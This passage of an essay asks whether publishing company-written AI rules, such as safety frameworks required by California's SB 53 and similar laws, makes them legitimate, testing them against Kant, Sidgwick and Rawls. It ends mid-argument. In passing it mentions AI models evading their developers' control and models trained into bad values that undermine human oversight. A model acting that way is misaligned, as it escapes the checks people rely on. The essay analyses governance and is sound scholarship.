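# Does publishing a company's AI rules make them legitimate? Publicity, transparency and public authorship

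## Company-written AI rules and the laws that require their publication

Company-written AI rules set out how a developer's AI models should behave and how the developer will deal with the dangers they pose. The developer writes these rules, amends them when it sees fit and applies them to its own products. Until recently, it also decided whether to publish them. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish one kind of rule. New York and Illinois have very similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own disclosure requirements.

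The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own plan. The legislators left the substance of the plan to the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". On that reading, a company can satisfy the law with a thin plan if it publishes the plan honestly and follows it.

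If a private company writes a rule and the state then requires the company to publish and follow it, does the rule gain a standing it lacked as company policy?

One argument that company-written rules are legitimate is that elected representatives chose to have companies write them (the state Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0), and legislatures often leave others to fill in the details. They may also have good reason to do so. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence before anyone fixes stricter rules. But a legislature that delegates a task normally states what the delegate has to achieve, so that somebody can test the result. California's legislators listed ten topics that a plan must address and set no level of safety for any of them. They decided that there would be rules and who would write them, and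 it is far from clear that the legitimacy of those decisions extends to whatever the company then writes.

AI developers differ in two respects from a carmaker, which needs no special standing to write its engineering manual and whose customers can buy another car if they dislike it. First, the risks that SB 53 covers fall on people who may never have used the product. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Second, customers have little choice. The think tank Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, estimated that five to eight companies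 fall under the law, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

### Safety frameworks and model-behaviour documents

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework". A typical clause requires a precaution once a model reaches a given level of danger. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability level must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release. The clause constrains OpenAI, but OpenAI defined "High", runs the tests and judges what counts as sufficient.

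A model-behaviour document covers a model's everyday conduct, including whose instructions it follows, what it refuses and how it handles contested subjects. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the sources of instruction. When a user's request conflicts with the instructions of the business that built the app, the model should generally follow the business, within limits that OpenAI sets. Anyone who has used a customer-service chatbot has been subject to a rule like this, usually without knowing it.

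The three state laws deal almost entirely with safety frameworks. All ten topics in the California statute concern catastrophic risk or how it is managed. The report that a developer must post with each new model lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but it need not fully describe how the model treats the people who talk to it. The ban on materially false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. These laws therefore leave a developer free to publish its behaviour document or to stop publishing it. Publishing a safety framework used to be voluntary too. California's legislators found that the major developers had already made it an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and the law made it mandatory.

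### Legitimacy and the terms around it

Power is legitimate when someone rightfully holds it and rightfully uses it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is rightful. A population may trust a ruler who has no right to rule, or resent an official who has every right to act. The difference matters for disclosure laws because publication can raise trust without changing whether the power is rightful. The legislators who passed SB 53 declared that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and the last of these concerns perceived legitimacy.

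Authority is narrower than legitimacy. It is the right to make the rules, and a company might make good rules and apply them properly without having that right.

Transparency is the actual release of information about rules, reasons or conduct, while publicity is the requirement that rules and their justification can be openly known by the people they govern. Suppose a company posts a rule on its website but hides its real reason for the rule, because the rule would collapse if people learned that reason. The company has been transparent about the rule but has failed the publicity requirement. An unposted rule can meet that requirement if neither the rule nor its justification depends on people's ignorance.

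Accountability, roughly as the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it, is a relation in which an actor must explain itself to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Posting a document on a website does not create that relation by itself, because the company can ignore readers' objections.

Public authorship means making and amending rules through institutions that act for the people governed, such as a legislature or an agency that answers to one. A company that invites comments on a draft and then decides alone what to do with them has consulted the public but has not given it authorship of the rules.

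### What power is for, how it is used and who may use it

The philosopher Seth Lazar, writing about the power that computing systems give some people over others, separates three questions: what the power is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. If the traffic lights fail at a busy crossroads, a passer-by might step in to direct the traffic. Her purpose is good and she gives each road a fair turn, but drivers can still question whether she has the right to direct them.

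The same questions apply to a rule that a developer will not release a model with some dangerous capability until it has safeguards in place. One is whether the rule serves to prevent mass casualties or chiefly to reassure customers and regulators. Another is how the company uses the rule, which depends on its conduct, for instance whether it keeps the threshold in place the week after a competitor releases a stronger model. The hardest is who should decide how much risk of mass death is tolerable, since the people who would die have not obviously given that decision to the company.

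Readers of a published framework can assess its stated purpose and, if they also have a record of the company's decisions, its use. But publication does not change who wrote the framework. Defenders of disclosure reply that citizens who can read the rules can also press their representatives to replace them, so leaving the rules in place becomes a kind of acceptance. Much of the disagreement over transparency is about whether failing to intervene amounts to authorising. In the crossroads case, it plausibly does if the arrangement lasts ten minutes, but less plausibly if it lasts ten years.

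### What the laws require

The state statutes define a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. All three states also require reports of any critical safety incident, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model.

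| Law | Whom it covers | What must be disclosed, and to whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | **Public:** safety framework (large developers); a report with each new model. **Office of Emergency Services:** critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from the company's internal use of its models (large developers) | 1 January 2026 |
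| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | **Public:** as in California. **New office in the Department of Financial Services:** incidents; internal-use summaries and a statement of ownership (large developers) | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | **Public:** a report with each new model; safety framework and redacted audit report (large developers). **Emergency management agency:** incidents, which also go to the attorney general; internal-use summaries and a statement of ownership (large developers) | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
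| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with more duties for models of "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | **Public:** a summary of training content. **EU regulators:** technical documentation on request; for systemic-risk models, serious incidents and, under the code, the safety framework | 2 August 2025 for these duties |

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give the start dates for those states' laws. SB 53's text gives no start date, but the law firm Alston & Bird reports that the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

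The state laws resemble each other by design. MultiState, in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, describes their definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, and adds that OpenAI has endorsed the pattern as the basis of a de facto national standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), also expects developers to treat the three laws as a national standard, since they run the same models everywhere. If so, a resident of Ohio or Kenya will live under frameworks that a company wrote to satisfy legislators the resident could not vote for. Anyone who claims that state legislatures lend their authority to these rules has to account for that lack of a vote.

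New York's RAISE Act gives a public body somewhat more room to shape what companies disclose. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, but each company still decides what its framework commits it to. EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) that registration of large developers is already open, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November.

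Illinois's law goes further on checking compliance, as it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley interprets the audit requirement as a move away from relying on companies' own accounts of their compliance (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The auditor must establish whether the company met the statute's requirements, including the company's duty to follow its own framework, but the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether that framework was strict enough.

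The EU and California differ in who reads a company's framework. According to Brookings, a company posts its framework publicly in California but submits it privately to regulators in the EU. The regulators' job is to ask questions about the framework. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began a year later. Companies can show compliance with those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code in a process that the European Commission ran, so a public institution helped decide what a framework must address, though each company still writes its own.

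### What a judge of these regimes has to check

Someone deciding whether disclosure makes company-written rules legitimate has to establish eight things. The list starts with the rule itself, then covers the record of how the company uses it, and ends with the people who could do something about it.

1. Could the company openly state the principle it is acting on and still achieve its aim? Immanuel Kant proposed a test of this kind in the eighteenth century.
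2. Are the reasons for the rule, as well as its text, open to the people it governs, in a form they can assess? John Rawls, the twentieth-century political philosopher, and Lazar both make demands of this sort.
3. Is the published text clear and complete, and does the company follow it?
4. When something goes wrong, how much of what the company reports to the state ever reaches the public?
5. Can employees who know that a public statement is false correct it without losing their jobs?
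6. Which body can make the company answer questions, and what can that body do if the answers are bad?
7. Does the company publish before it takes the decision that matters, while others can still influence it, or afterwards?
8. How do the rules compare with ones that the public writes through its own institutions, and can openness make up for the difference?

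## Could the company state its rule openly? Applying Kant's test

Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) is a short work on how states might stop going to war. In its second appendix, Kant proposed a quick test for injustice in politics. Actions affecting other people's rights, he wrote, "are unjust if their maxim is not consistent with publicity". A maxim is the principle a person acts on, including what they will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose.

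To apply Kant's test, one states a maxim in full, supposes that everyone concerned knows it, and asks what would follow. A landlord's maxim might be to collect a deposit from each tenant, promise to return it, and then find an excuse to keep it. Tenants who knew this would refuse to pay deposits, so the landlord can succeed only by hiding the maxim. Kant treated this need for secrecy as a mark of injustice. He also counted it against a maxim if stating it openly would inevitably lead everyone to oppose it, since he thought only the maxim's injustice could explain that.

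Kant's examples concern states. A state that means to break its treaties whenever its survival is at stake cannot announce this, because nobody would ally with it. A large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour cannot announce this either, because the small states would unite against it.

Kant's test concerns what would happen if people knew the maxim, so an unpublished rule can pass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Kant had in mind an ideal, rational public, and he applied the test to maxims, which leaves room for secrecy about particular actions. Zinkin (2016), in *Making the Ideal Real*, goes further and finds in Kant a moral duty not to keep one's maxims secret. David Luban argued in 1996 that officials are most likely to form policies that could survive publicity if those policies will probably be made public. That is a decent argument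 for SB 53, since a company that must publish a rule has a reason to apply Kant's test while drafting it.

Kant also offered the test only as a way to recognise what is unjust. A maxim that fails is unjust, but one that passes may be unjust too, so a company whose rule passes has answered only one objection to it.

### Lowering a safeguard when a rival ships without it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main statement of how it handles severe risks. Its "Marginal risk" section allows OpenAI to adjust its own safeguards in an area where another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share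 information to back that up.

This clause appears still to be in force. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised to "evolve" the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that another version was on the way. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the company's new Astra model under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

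The clause is not in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53, and that document's sections on assessing and mitigating risk contain nothing about rivals. OpenAI does say there that it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. So the company states its maxim openly, but someone who reads only the statutory document's sections on safeguards will miss it.

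Publication does not defeat the maxim, since OpenAI announced it in April 2025 and can still act on it. The case resembles Kant's example of the state that breaks its treaties, because OpenAI both makes the promise and decides when circumstances release it from that promise. But OpenAI announced the exception along with the promise, so nobody who read the framework can complain of being misled. A maxim of secretly lowering safeguards would fail the test, because it would work only while the public believed the old safeguards were still in place. OpenAI's clause passes because the company has a duty to acknowledge each adjustment.

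It is harder to tell whether the clause would provoke justified opposition. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time, but criticism in the press is far from the universal opposition Kant described. A rational public might accept the clause, reasoning that one company's strict safeguard protects fewer people once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. It might equally object that a second poorly guarded model gives attackers another way to get the capability, and that OpenAI alone judges whether the risk has risen "meaningfully".

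If every developer adopted the same clause and kept to it, no downward spiral could start, because the developer with the weakest safeguards would already be below its rivals and the clause would not let it go lower. But a developer with no such rule could drop its safeguards as far as it liked, and the others could then come down to just above its level. The least careful company would set the standard for the rest, and the people exposed to the risk would have had no say. A common minimum that also bound that company would remove the problem. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards for developers.

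### Reading every unclear clause so as to permit a launch

Now suppose a company's maxim is that where one of its rules is unclear, it will read the rule in whatever way lets it launch. This matters because safety frameworks leave a lot to interpretation. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case and recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A reviewer at the blog ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

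One clause in the framework illustrates the problem. OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a model with "High" cybersecurity capability. But when it describes the associated danger, it links that danger to a second capability, carrying out long tasks without human direction. The text is ambiguous about whether a model with only the first capability needs the safeguards, which was the central question in a later dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model.

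If a developer announced the launch-friendly maxim, readers would ignore every unclear clause and treat the framework as binding only where the wording left the company no choice. OpenAI says it wants the public, governments and other companies to be able to "trust in our adherence to this policy", but nobody could have that trust after such an announcement. The maxim defeats the purpose of having a framework. Kant complained of the same technique in diplomacy, where politicians word their treaties "with such expressions as can on occasion be interpreted to one's own advantage".

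Even if the company's only purpose was to launch, and it could announce the maxim and launch anyway, it would still face justified opposition, because the people at risk would lose their protection in exactly the cases that required judgement. They would have no such complaint about a company that said its safety group settled unclear cases and published its reading of the clause before launch.

OpenAI openly states who settles doubtful cases, but not a principle for settling them. An outsider cannot use Kant's test to find out whether a company follows the bad maxim, since few companies would write it down and some managers might follow it without admitting it to themselves. The best available evidence is the pattern of decisions. If a developer interpreted a dozen unclear clauses over several launches, and every time in favour of release, that pattern would need explaining.

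### Withholding dangerous detail under a published rule

A third maxim is to withhold technical detail that would help someone build a weapon, and to publish the rule for withholding it. Publishing this rule does not undermine it, because a would-be attacker who knows the rule still lacks the detail.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police force planning a raid on the local mafia. Announcing the date would warn the targets, but the police can announce that they carry out surprise raids. Governments sometimes go further and refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which American lawyers call a Glomar response. Even then, the government can publish the rule for when officials may answer in this way. According to the encyclopedia, such a rule can pass Kant's test if the public can discuss the permitted grounds for secrecy and there are procedural checks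 on how officials use them.

OpenAI reserves the right to redact its disclosures "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". This clause does less well on both of those conditions. The words "such as" leave room for grounds that the company has not listed, and the company decides what is necessary. The two grounds it lists also protect different people, since withholding a recipe for a pathogen protects potential victims and withholding a trade secret protects OpenAI. The state laws also permit redactions, under their own conditions.

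A rule of hiding embarrassing results and calling them dangerous would fail Kant's test, because the label works only if readers believe it. But a redacted page looks the same under the honest rule and the dishonest one. Publishing a rule for secrecy is therefore of limited use unless someone outside the company can read the full text and check whether the redactions fit the rule.

### How specific the maxim should be, and why self-defeat matters

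The police example shows a weakness in Kant's test that Luban pressed. "We will raid the mafia on Tuesday" fails the test and "we carry out surprise raids" passes it, although the police might be acting on both at once. The more specific the maxim, the more likely it is that publishing it will defeat it. If Kant required very specific maxims, his test would condemn every justified secret, but if he allowed very general ones, almost anything would pass. For example, a company that reads unclear clauses in its own favour could say that it "interprets its framework in the light of experience", and no reader would object.

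Kant did not say how specifically a maxim must be stated. For company-written rules, a reasonable working answer is that the maxim must be specific enough for an outsider to predict what the company would do with a given model. "In the light of experience" does not allow any such prediction, so it does not count as a statement of the maxim. This stops a company from passing the test with a platitude, but it does not solve the problem completely. A police maxim that included the date of a raid would meet this standard, and nobody should want the police to publish that.

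The police example also raises the question of why self-defeat should be a sign of injustice. Kant offered no argument, saying that his principle, like an axiom, was certain but could not be demonstrated. Yet the raid is not unjust, and it would fail if the police announced its date. Luban suggested that such a failure counts against a maxim only if whatever causes it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The landlord's tenants are right to refuse to pay, because he means to cheat them. The mafiosi hide to escape arrest, and their reaction is no evidence of whether the police are acting justly.

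This distinction helps in judging AI companies. If attackers would exploit a published weakness in a safeguard, the company's silence about it is no evidence of wrongdoing. If regulators would stop trusting a framework once they learned how the company interprets it, they would have good reason to, and the company's silence is a bad sign. Companies may also fear that readers will misunderstand a complicated rule. According to the encyclopedia entry, distrust that comes only from a taste for simple rules has little bearing on whether a rule is just.

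Kant presented his test as easy for anyone to apply, but Luban's repaired version requires a judgement about whose objections are justified. People who disagree about that will disagree about the result.

Kant's better-known demand that people act only on maxims they could will as universal laws may explain why self-defeat matters. On a reading Christine Korsgaard sets out, a maxim is wrong if it would stop working once everyone acted on it. A false promise gets a person money only because most people keep their promises, so the liar takes advantage of a practice that others maintain. A company that relies on a framework's reputation for strictness while secretly reading it loosely takes advantage of the companies that keep their word in a similar way.

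### Sidgwick's defence of secrecy

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy could sometimes make an action right. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by how much happiness they produce. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he compared celibacy with lying, either of which would be a disaster if everybody practised it. Society can safely announce that celibacy is permissible, because natural desires will keep it rare. But if society announced that beneficial lies were permissible, the feeling against lying would weaken and lies would spread. A utilitarian might therefore be right to tell a useful lie but wrong to defend it in public. Sidgwick concluded that the doctrine that secrecy can justify an action should itself be kept fairly secret.

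An AI executive could reason in the same way. Suppose she believes she can safely relax a safeguard for a few trusted customers, but that less careful companies would copy her if they heard of it. On Sidgwick's view, she might be right to make the exception quietly and to discourage the idea that such exceptions are ever justified. The argument is serious because the harm she fears from publicity is real and would fall on other people.

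Luban replied that Sidgwick had moved from rule by an enlightened few to "conspiratorial utilitarianism". The objection is strongest as a point about oversight. A government that uses Glomar responses admits that it sometimes hides its reasons, so citizens can argue about when it should. Under Sidgwick's doctrine, the public does not know there is anything to argue about. He justified this on the grounds that ordinary people lack time, misread rules and stretch exceptions. But the executive has limitations too, as well as a financial interest in finding that the exception is safe, and nobody is in a position to tell her if she is wrong.

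Sidgwick believed his reasons for concealing useful lies would disappear in a community of perfectly enlightened utilitarians. Adrian Piper argued that reasons for secrecy might remain even there. If everyone knew that people kept promises only when a calculation favoured it, nobody could predict anyone else's behaviour, and cooperation would suffer. This strengthens Sidgwick's case for secrecy in theory. But it gives a company a reason to avoid hidden exceptions altogether, because governments and other developers plan around its rules, and one exposed exception would lead them to doubt the rest.

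Kant's test by itself does not refute Sidgwick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a utilitarian could restate the doctrine as "any means should be deemed appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal", and this might survive publication. This is the problem of generality again. The main objection to the secret exception is that there is no check on the person making it.

### What a powerful company can afford to say

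Kant himself identified the most serious limit of the test. He wrote that surviving publicity does not show that a maxim is just, "since no one who has decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans".

Under Kant's test, the stronger party can safely announce more maxims, as his discussion of rebellion shows. Kant argued that a people planning to overthrow a tyrant could not make the right to rebel a condition of setting up the state, because a ruler whom the people may lawfully coerce is not a ruler. The tyrant, by contrast, can announce that he will execute the ringleaders of any revolt, because he is too strong for the announcement to hurt him. Kant concluded that rebellion is illegitimate, even though he accepted that the tyrant had violated the people's rights and would suffer no injustice by being deposed. Similarly, a large state that knew nobody would intervene could openly declare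 that it intended to absorb its neighbour, but the plan would still be unjust.

Suppose a dominant AI developer publishes a rule that most people dislike, and loses nothing by it. Its customers stay because there are few alternatives, many of the people at risk were never customers, and legislators do not act. The rule has passed the test, but this shows only that the company could withstand the opposition. If a small firm with many competitors published the same rule and kept its customers, that would be at least weak evidence that they accepted it. How much passing the test shows depends on what people could have done to the company if they objected.

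The dominant developer still deserves some credit, because its candour lets opponents see what they are opposing and organise against it.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is a small example of a rule that outlasted open criticism. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked the risk that models might become extremely persuasive. It dropped persuasion from the tracked risks in the April 2025 version, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version more than a year later.

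OpenAI does list harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its other document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designed to meet its legal obligations, though it describes its approach as exploratory. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so OpenAI probably included it because of the EU's rules. If so, legal obligation led OpenAI to do part of what open criticism had not.

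Kant thought that openness could indicate justice only where a "juridical condition" already existed, meaning a system of law that bound the strong as well as the weak. Between states, he thought this required a federation. For an AI company, it would require some authority that could stop the company from acting on a bad rule after announcing it. Defenders of disclosure can answer that publicity helps to create such authorities, and can point to California, where the law followed a voluntary practice.

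One could also avoid the problem of power by asking whether Kant's ideal public of rational people would accept the rule, whether or not they could prevent it. That requires a standard for what people can reasonably be asked to accept, which John Rawls tried to supply.

### Rules that need publicity in order to work

At the end of the appendix, Kant added an affirmative principle. He held that any maxim that can achieve its goal only if people know about it is in harmony with both right and politics. He reasoned that such a maxim must fit the public's general aim, which is happiness, and must respect the public's rights, because otherwise people would distrust it and it would fail. He gave no example and left developing the idea for another occasion.

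If a safety framework were a maxim of this kind, its publication would be evidence in its favour and would give defenders of company-written rules the positive argument that the negative test cannot provide. OpenAI comes close to claiming this when it writes that implementing its framework effectively requires both internal and external accountability.

Much of what a framework does for safety would work just as well in secret. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, tightened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. Those measures would have reduced the danger just as much if the company had never mentioned them. A company that only wanted to contain its models would need good internal rules but would not need to publish them.

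A company must make its commitments public if it wants other people to rely on them. A government cannot decide how much regulation is needed, and a rival cannot safely hold back a risky release, based on a promise they haven't seen. OpenAI's clause about rivals partly reflects this, because the company has to share information to show that its safeguards are still stronger than its rivals'.

Kant's principle covers only cases where the maxim itself must be known, so needing an audience is not enough. Someone selling a worthless medicine has to advertise it publicly but must hide the maxim of profiting from false hopes. A framework meant chiefly to reassure people is like the advertisement, because it would stop reassuring them once they knew its purpose. A framework meant to let outsiders hold the company to its word meets Kant's condition, provided that they can find out whether the company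 has kept its word and can act if it has not.

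## Are the reasons open to the people governed? Applying Rawls and Lazar

Kant's test is about what would happen if people knew a rule. John Rawls wanted people to actually know the principles they live under, and to know that everyone else knows them too.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls tried to work out which principles free and equal people would agree to for their society. He imagined them choosing behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides each person's wealth, talents, sex, race and religion, so that nobody can rig the principles in their own favour. He also limited what they may choose. One limit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, is publicity, which means they must assume that everyone will know the principles and recognise them as the basis for living together. They must therefore reject any principle that works only while people are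 ignorant of it or deceived about it.

Rawls noticed that everyone might follow a principle without its being public. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, uses this point to separate Rawls's demand for publicity from weaker ones. Suppose every household in a village quietly gives a tenth of its income to the poor and believes it is the only one that does. They all act on the same principle, but nobody can appeal to it when a neighbour stops giving.

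The reason for the condition is respect. If people cooperate only because somebody has told them a false story about how their society works, that person has managed them rather than treated them as free and equal. This applies even when the story is a "noble lie" that makes everyone better off.

### What Rawls's three levels would ask of a company

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls divided the publicity condition into three levels. The most basic is that citizens know and accept the principles, know that others do, and can see that their main institutions live up to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means a rule must be definite enough for people to know what it requires, depend on facts they can find out, and allow them to verify that others are complying, at least overall. For example, people can see whether the streets are clean even if they can't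 check whether a particular stranger drops litter. Rawls held his own theory to this standard. He did not want principles of justice to distribute welfare, partly because nobody can measure welfare accurately enough for citizens to use it as a common yardstick.

For a company, this level means that anyone subject to a rule can find it and tell whether the company follows it. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and both publish safety frameworks, so the rules are easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether the companies follow them. A promise to "sufficiently minimise" a risk has the same defect as a promise to distribute welfare fairly, because readers have no common way to measure the result.

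Rawls's next level concerns the general beliefs that support the principles, such as beliefs about human nature and how institutions work. Citizens should be able to share these beliefs because ordinary methods of inquiry support them. A principle that rested on a private revelation or a study nobody else could read would fail this test.

Anthropic does fairly well here on some points. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and explains that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with bad values without knowing it. Outsiders can check this claim against a large body of published research. But Anthropic also says it builds such models because it thinks powerful AI is probably coming anyway, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the field to others.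 Many informed people reject this, and no shared method of inquiry settles it. Each leading developer also has an interest in believing it, and it becomes truer the more developers act on it.

At the most demanding level, the full justification should be available to anyone who wants it. Rawls did not insist that everyone know it, since many people do not want to study political philosophy. A company would meet this demand if readers could find out why it had a rule, why it accepted that reason, and so on.

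The constitution goes a long way towards opening its reasons to the people governed. Anthropic gives reasons for most of what it asks of Claude and makes some unflattering admissions, for example that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. But Anthropic wrote the document mainly for Claude, and reasons that help a model understand its role may not be the ones a citizen would ask for.

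OpenAI also gives a purpose for many of the rules in its Model Spec and illustrates them with examples. The versions published in 2025 list three general goals: deploying models that empower developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. Including the last goal was candid, but Rawls wanted more. He thought anyone who exercises political power should justify it with reasons that all citizens can reasonably be expected to accept, which he called public reasons. A Christian may live by her faith, but if she wants the law to bind everyone, she needs reasons that non-Christians can share. OpenAI's wish to protect its reputation can explain a rule, but it doesn't give outsiders a reason to accept it. Some rules that shield OpenAI from lawsuits also protect the people who would otherwise sue, and OpenAI could justify those rules by the harm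 they prevent.

Safety frameworks contain less reasoning. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI explains how it picks the risks it tracks. But it does not justify setting the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths, when California's statute sets it at more than 50. It also does not say why the benefits of a release justify the danger that remains once the safeguards are "sufficient". People exposed to the danger would probably ask about these things first. The state laws require companies to publish these frameworks, but companies remain free to withdraw the documents that give the most reasoning.

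### Whether Rawls's condition applies to companies

Rawls's publicity condition limits which principles people may choose, but they still have to choose. Similarly, a school might require candidates for head pupil to be in their final year, but a final-year pupil still has to win the election. A company that publishes its rules and its reasons has met a condition of eligibility, but the people governed by those rules have not chosen them.

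A defender of company-written rules could reply that no one has ever actually chosen principles behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, so if free and equal people would choose OpenAI's threshold, perhaps it does not matter who drafted it. In a related objection to Rawls, Ronald Dworkin argued that an agreement nobody made cannot bind anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls answered that the thought experiment creates no new obligations and only helps people see what their existing convictions commit them to.

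That answer is good enough for Rawls but does not help the company. The thought experiment might show that a threshold is reasonable, but it cannot show that the public gave OpenAI the decision. It also tends to count against the company, because the principles Rawls thought people would choose include equal political liberties, such as the right to vote and take part in politics. People who chose those principles would expect to make their most important rules through real elections and legislatures.

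It is also unclear whether Rawls's condition applies to company-written rules, because he wrote it for what he called the basic structure of society, meaning the political constitution, the legal system, the economy and the family.

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, then a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, argues that some AI systems now belong to Rawls's basic structure. He starts from the idea that people and technology together make up institutions such as courts and welfare offices, so a new technology can change what the institution is. He then uses two of Rawls's grounds for applying principles of justice to a practice. One is that the practice is needed to stop many individually fair transactions from adding up to an unfair society. AI systems that decide on credit, insurance and benefits increasingly serve this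 purpose, since they turn people's past choices into their future options. The other is that the practice profoundly affects people's chances in life, as an algorithm does when it influences whether a defendant gets bail.

If Gabriel is right, whoever deploys AI in these settings needs a public rationale, and an organisation's private goals are not enough. Developers should also test their systems beforehand and explain in non-technical language how they perform, so that the public can debate them.

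The case against including AI companies in the basic structure starts from Rawls's idea that great influence alone does not make an institution basic. Religion has deeply shaped people's lives, but Rawls left it out because societies can cooperate without it, as they have without chatbots. A chatbot answering questions about politics or health also looks more like a newspaper than a court, and Rawls wrote in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that the requirements of public reason do not apply to "media of any kind". Gabriel accepts that the case for extending principles of justice beyond key institutions is "somewhat inconclusive".

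Gabriel's argument works best for particular uses of a model. A benefits office that uses a model to sort claims is part of the basic structure and has to justify what the model does. This requirement does not automatically cover the developer's general rules for the model. But if the developer has decided how the model should treat conflicting instructions or disputed facts, the office inherits some of those decisions, and it cannot fully justify its own conduct without the developer's reasons.

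Safety frameworks differ because they concern protection from mass death rather than the distribution of credit or benefits. Protecting people from violence is one of a society's most basic functions, so the rules for it seem to fall within the scope of Rawls's theory. But Rawls expected citizens to settle such matters through their political institutions, which counts against leaving the rules to companies.

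Gabriel has a fallback argument that does not depend on the basic structure. He cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that when a technology's impact is great enough, citizens have a right to be consulted and to influence the decisions. Otherwise they give private actors too much control over their future. Publishing reasons would be only a first step toward meeting that right, because it requires citizens to take part.

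### Lazar's argument from power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, avoids the dispute about the basic structure by starting from power wherever it occurs, in companies as well as states. He defines power as one-way control, in which A can shape B's prospects, options and beliefs but B cannot do the same to A. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms that determine how an institution works. Lazar counts it as governing when OpenAI decides which requests its models will refuse.

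His argument runs as follows.

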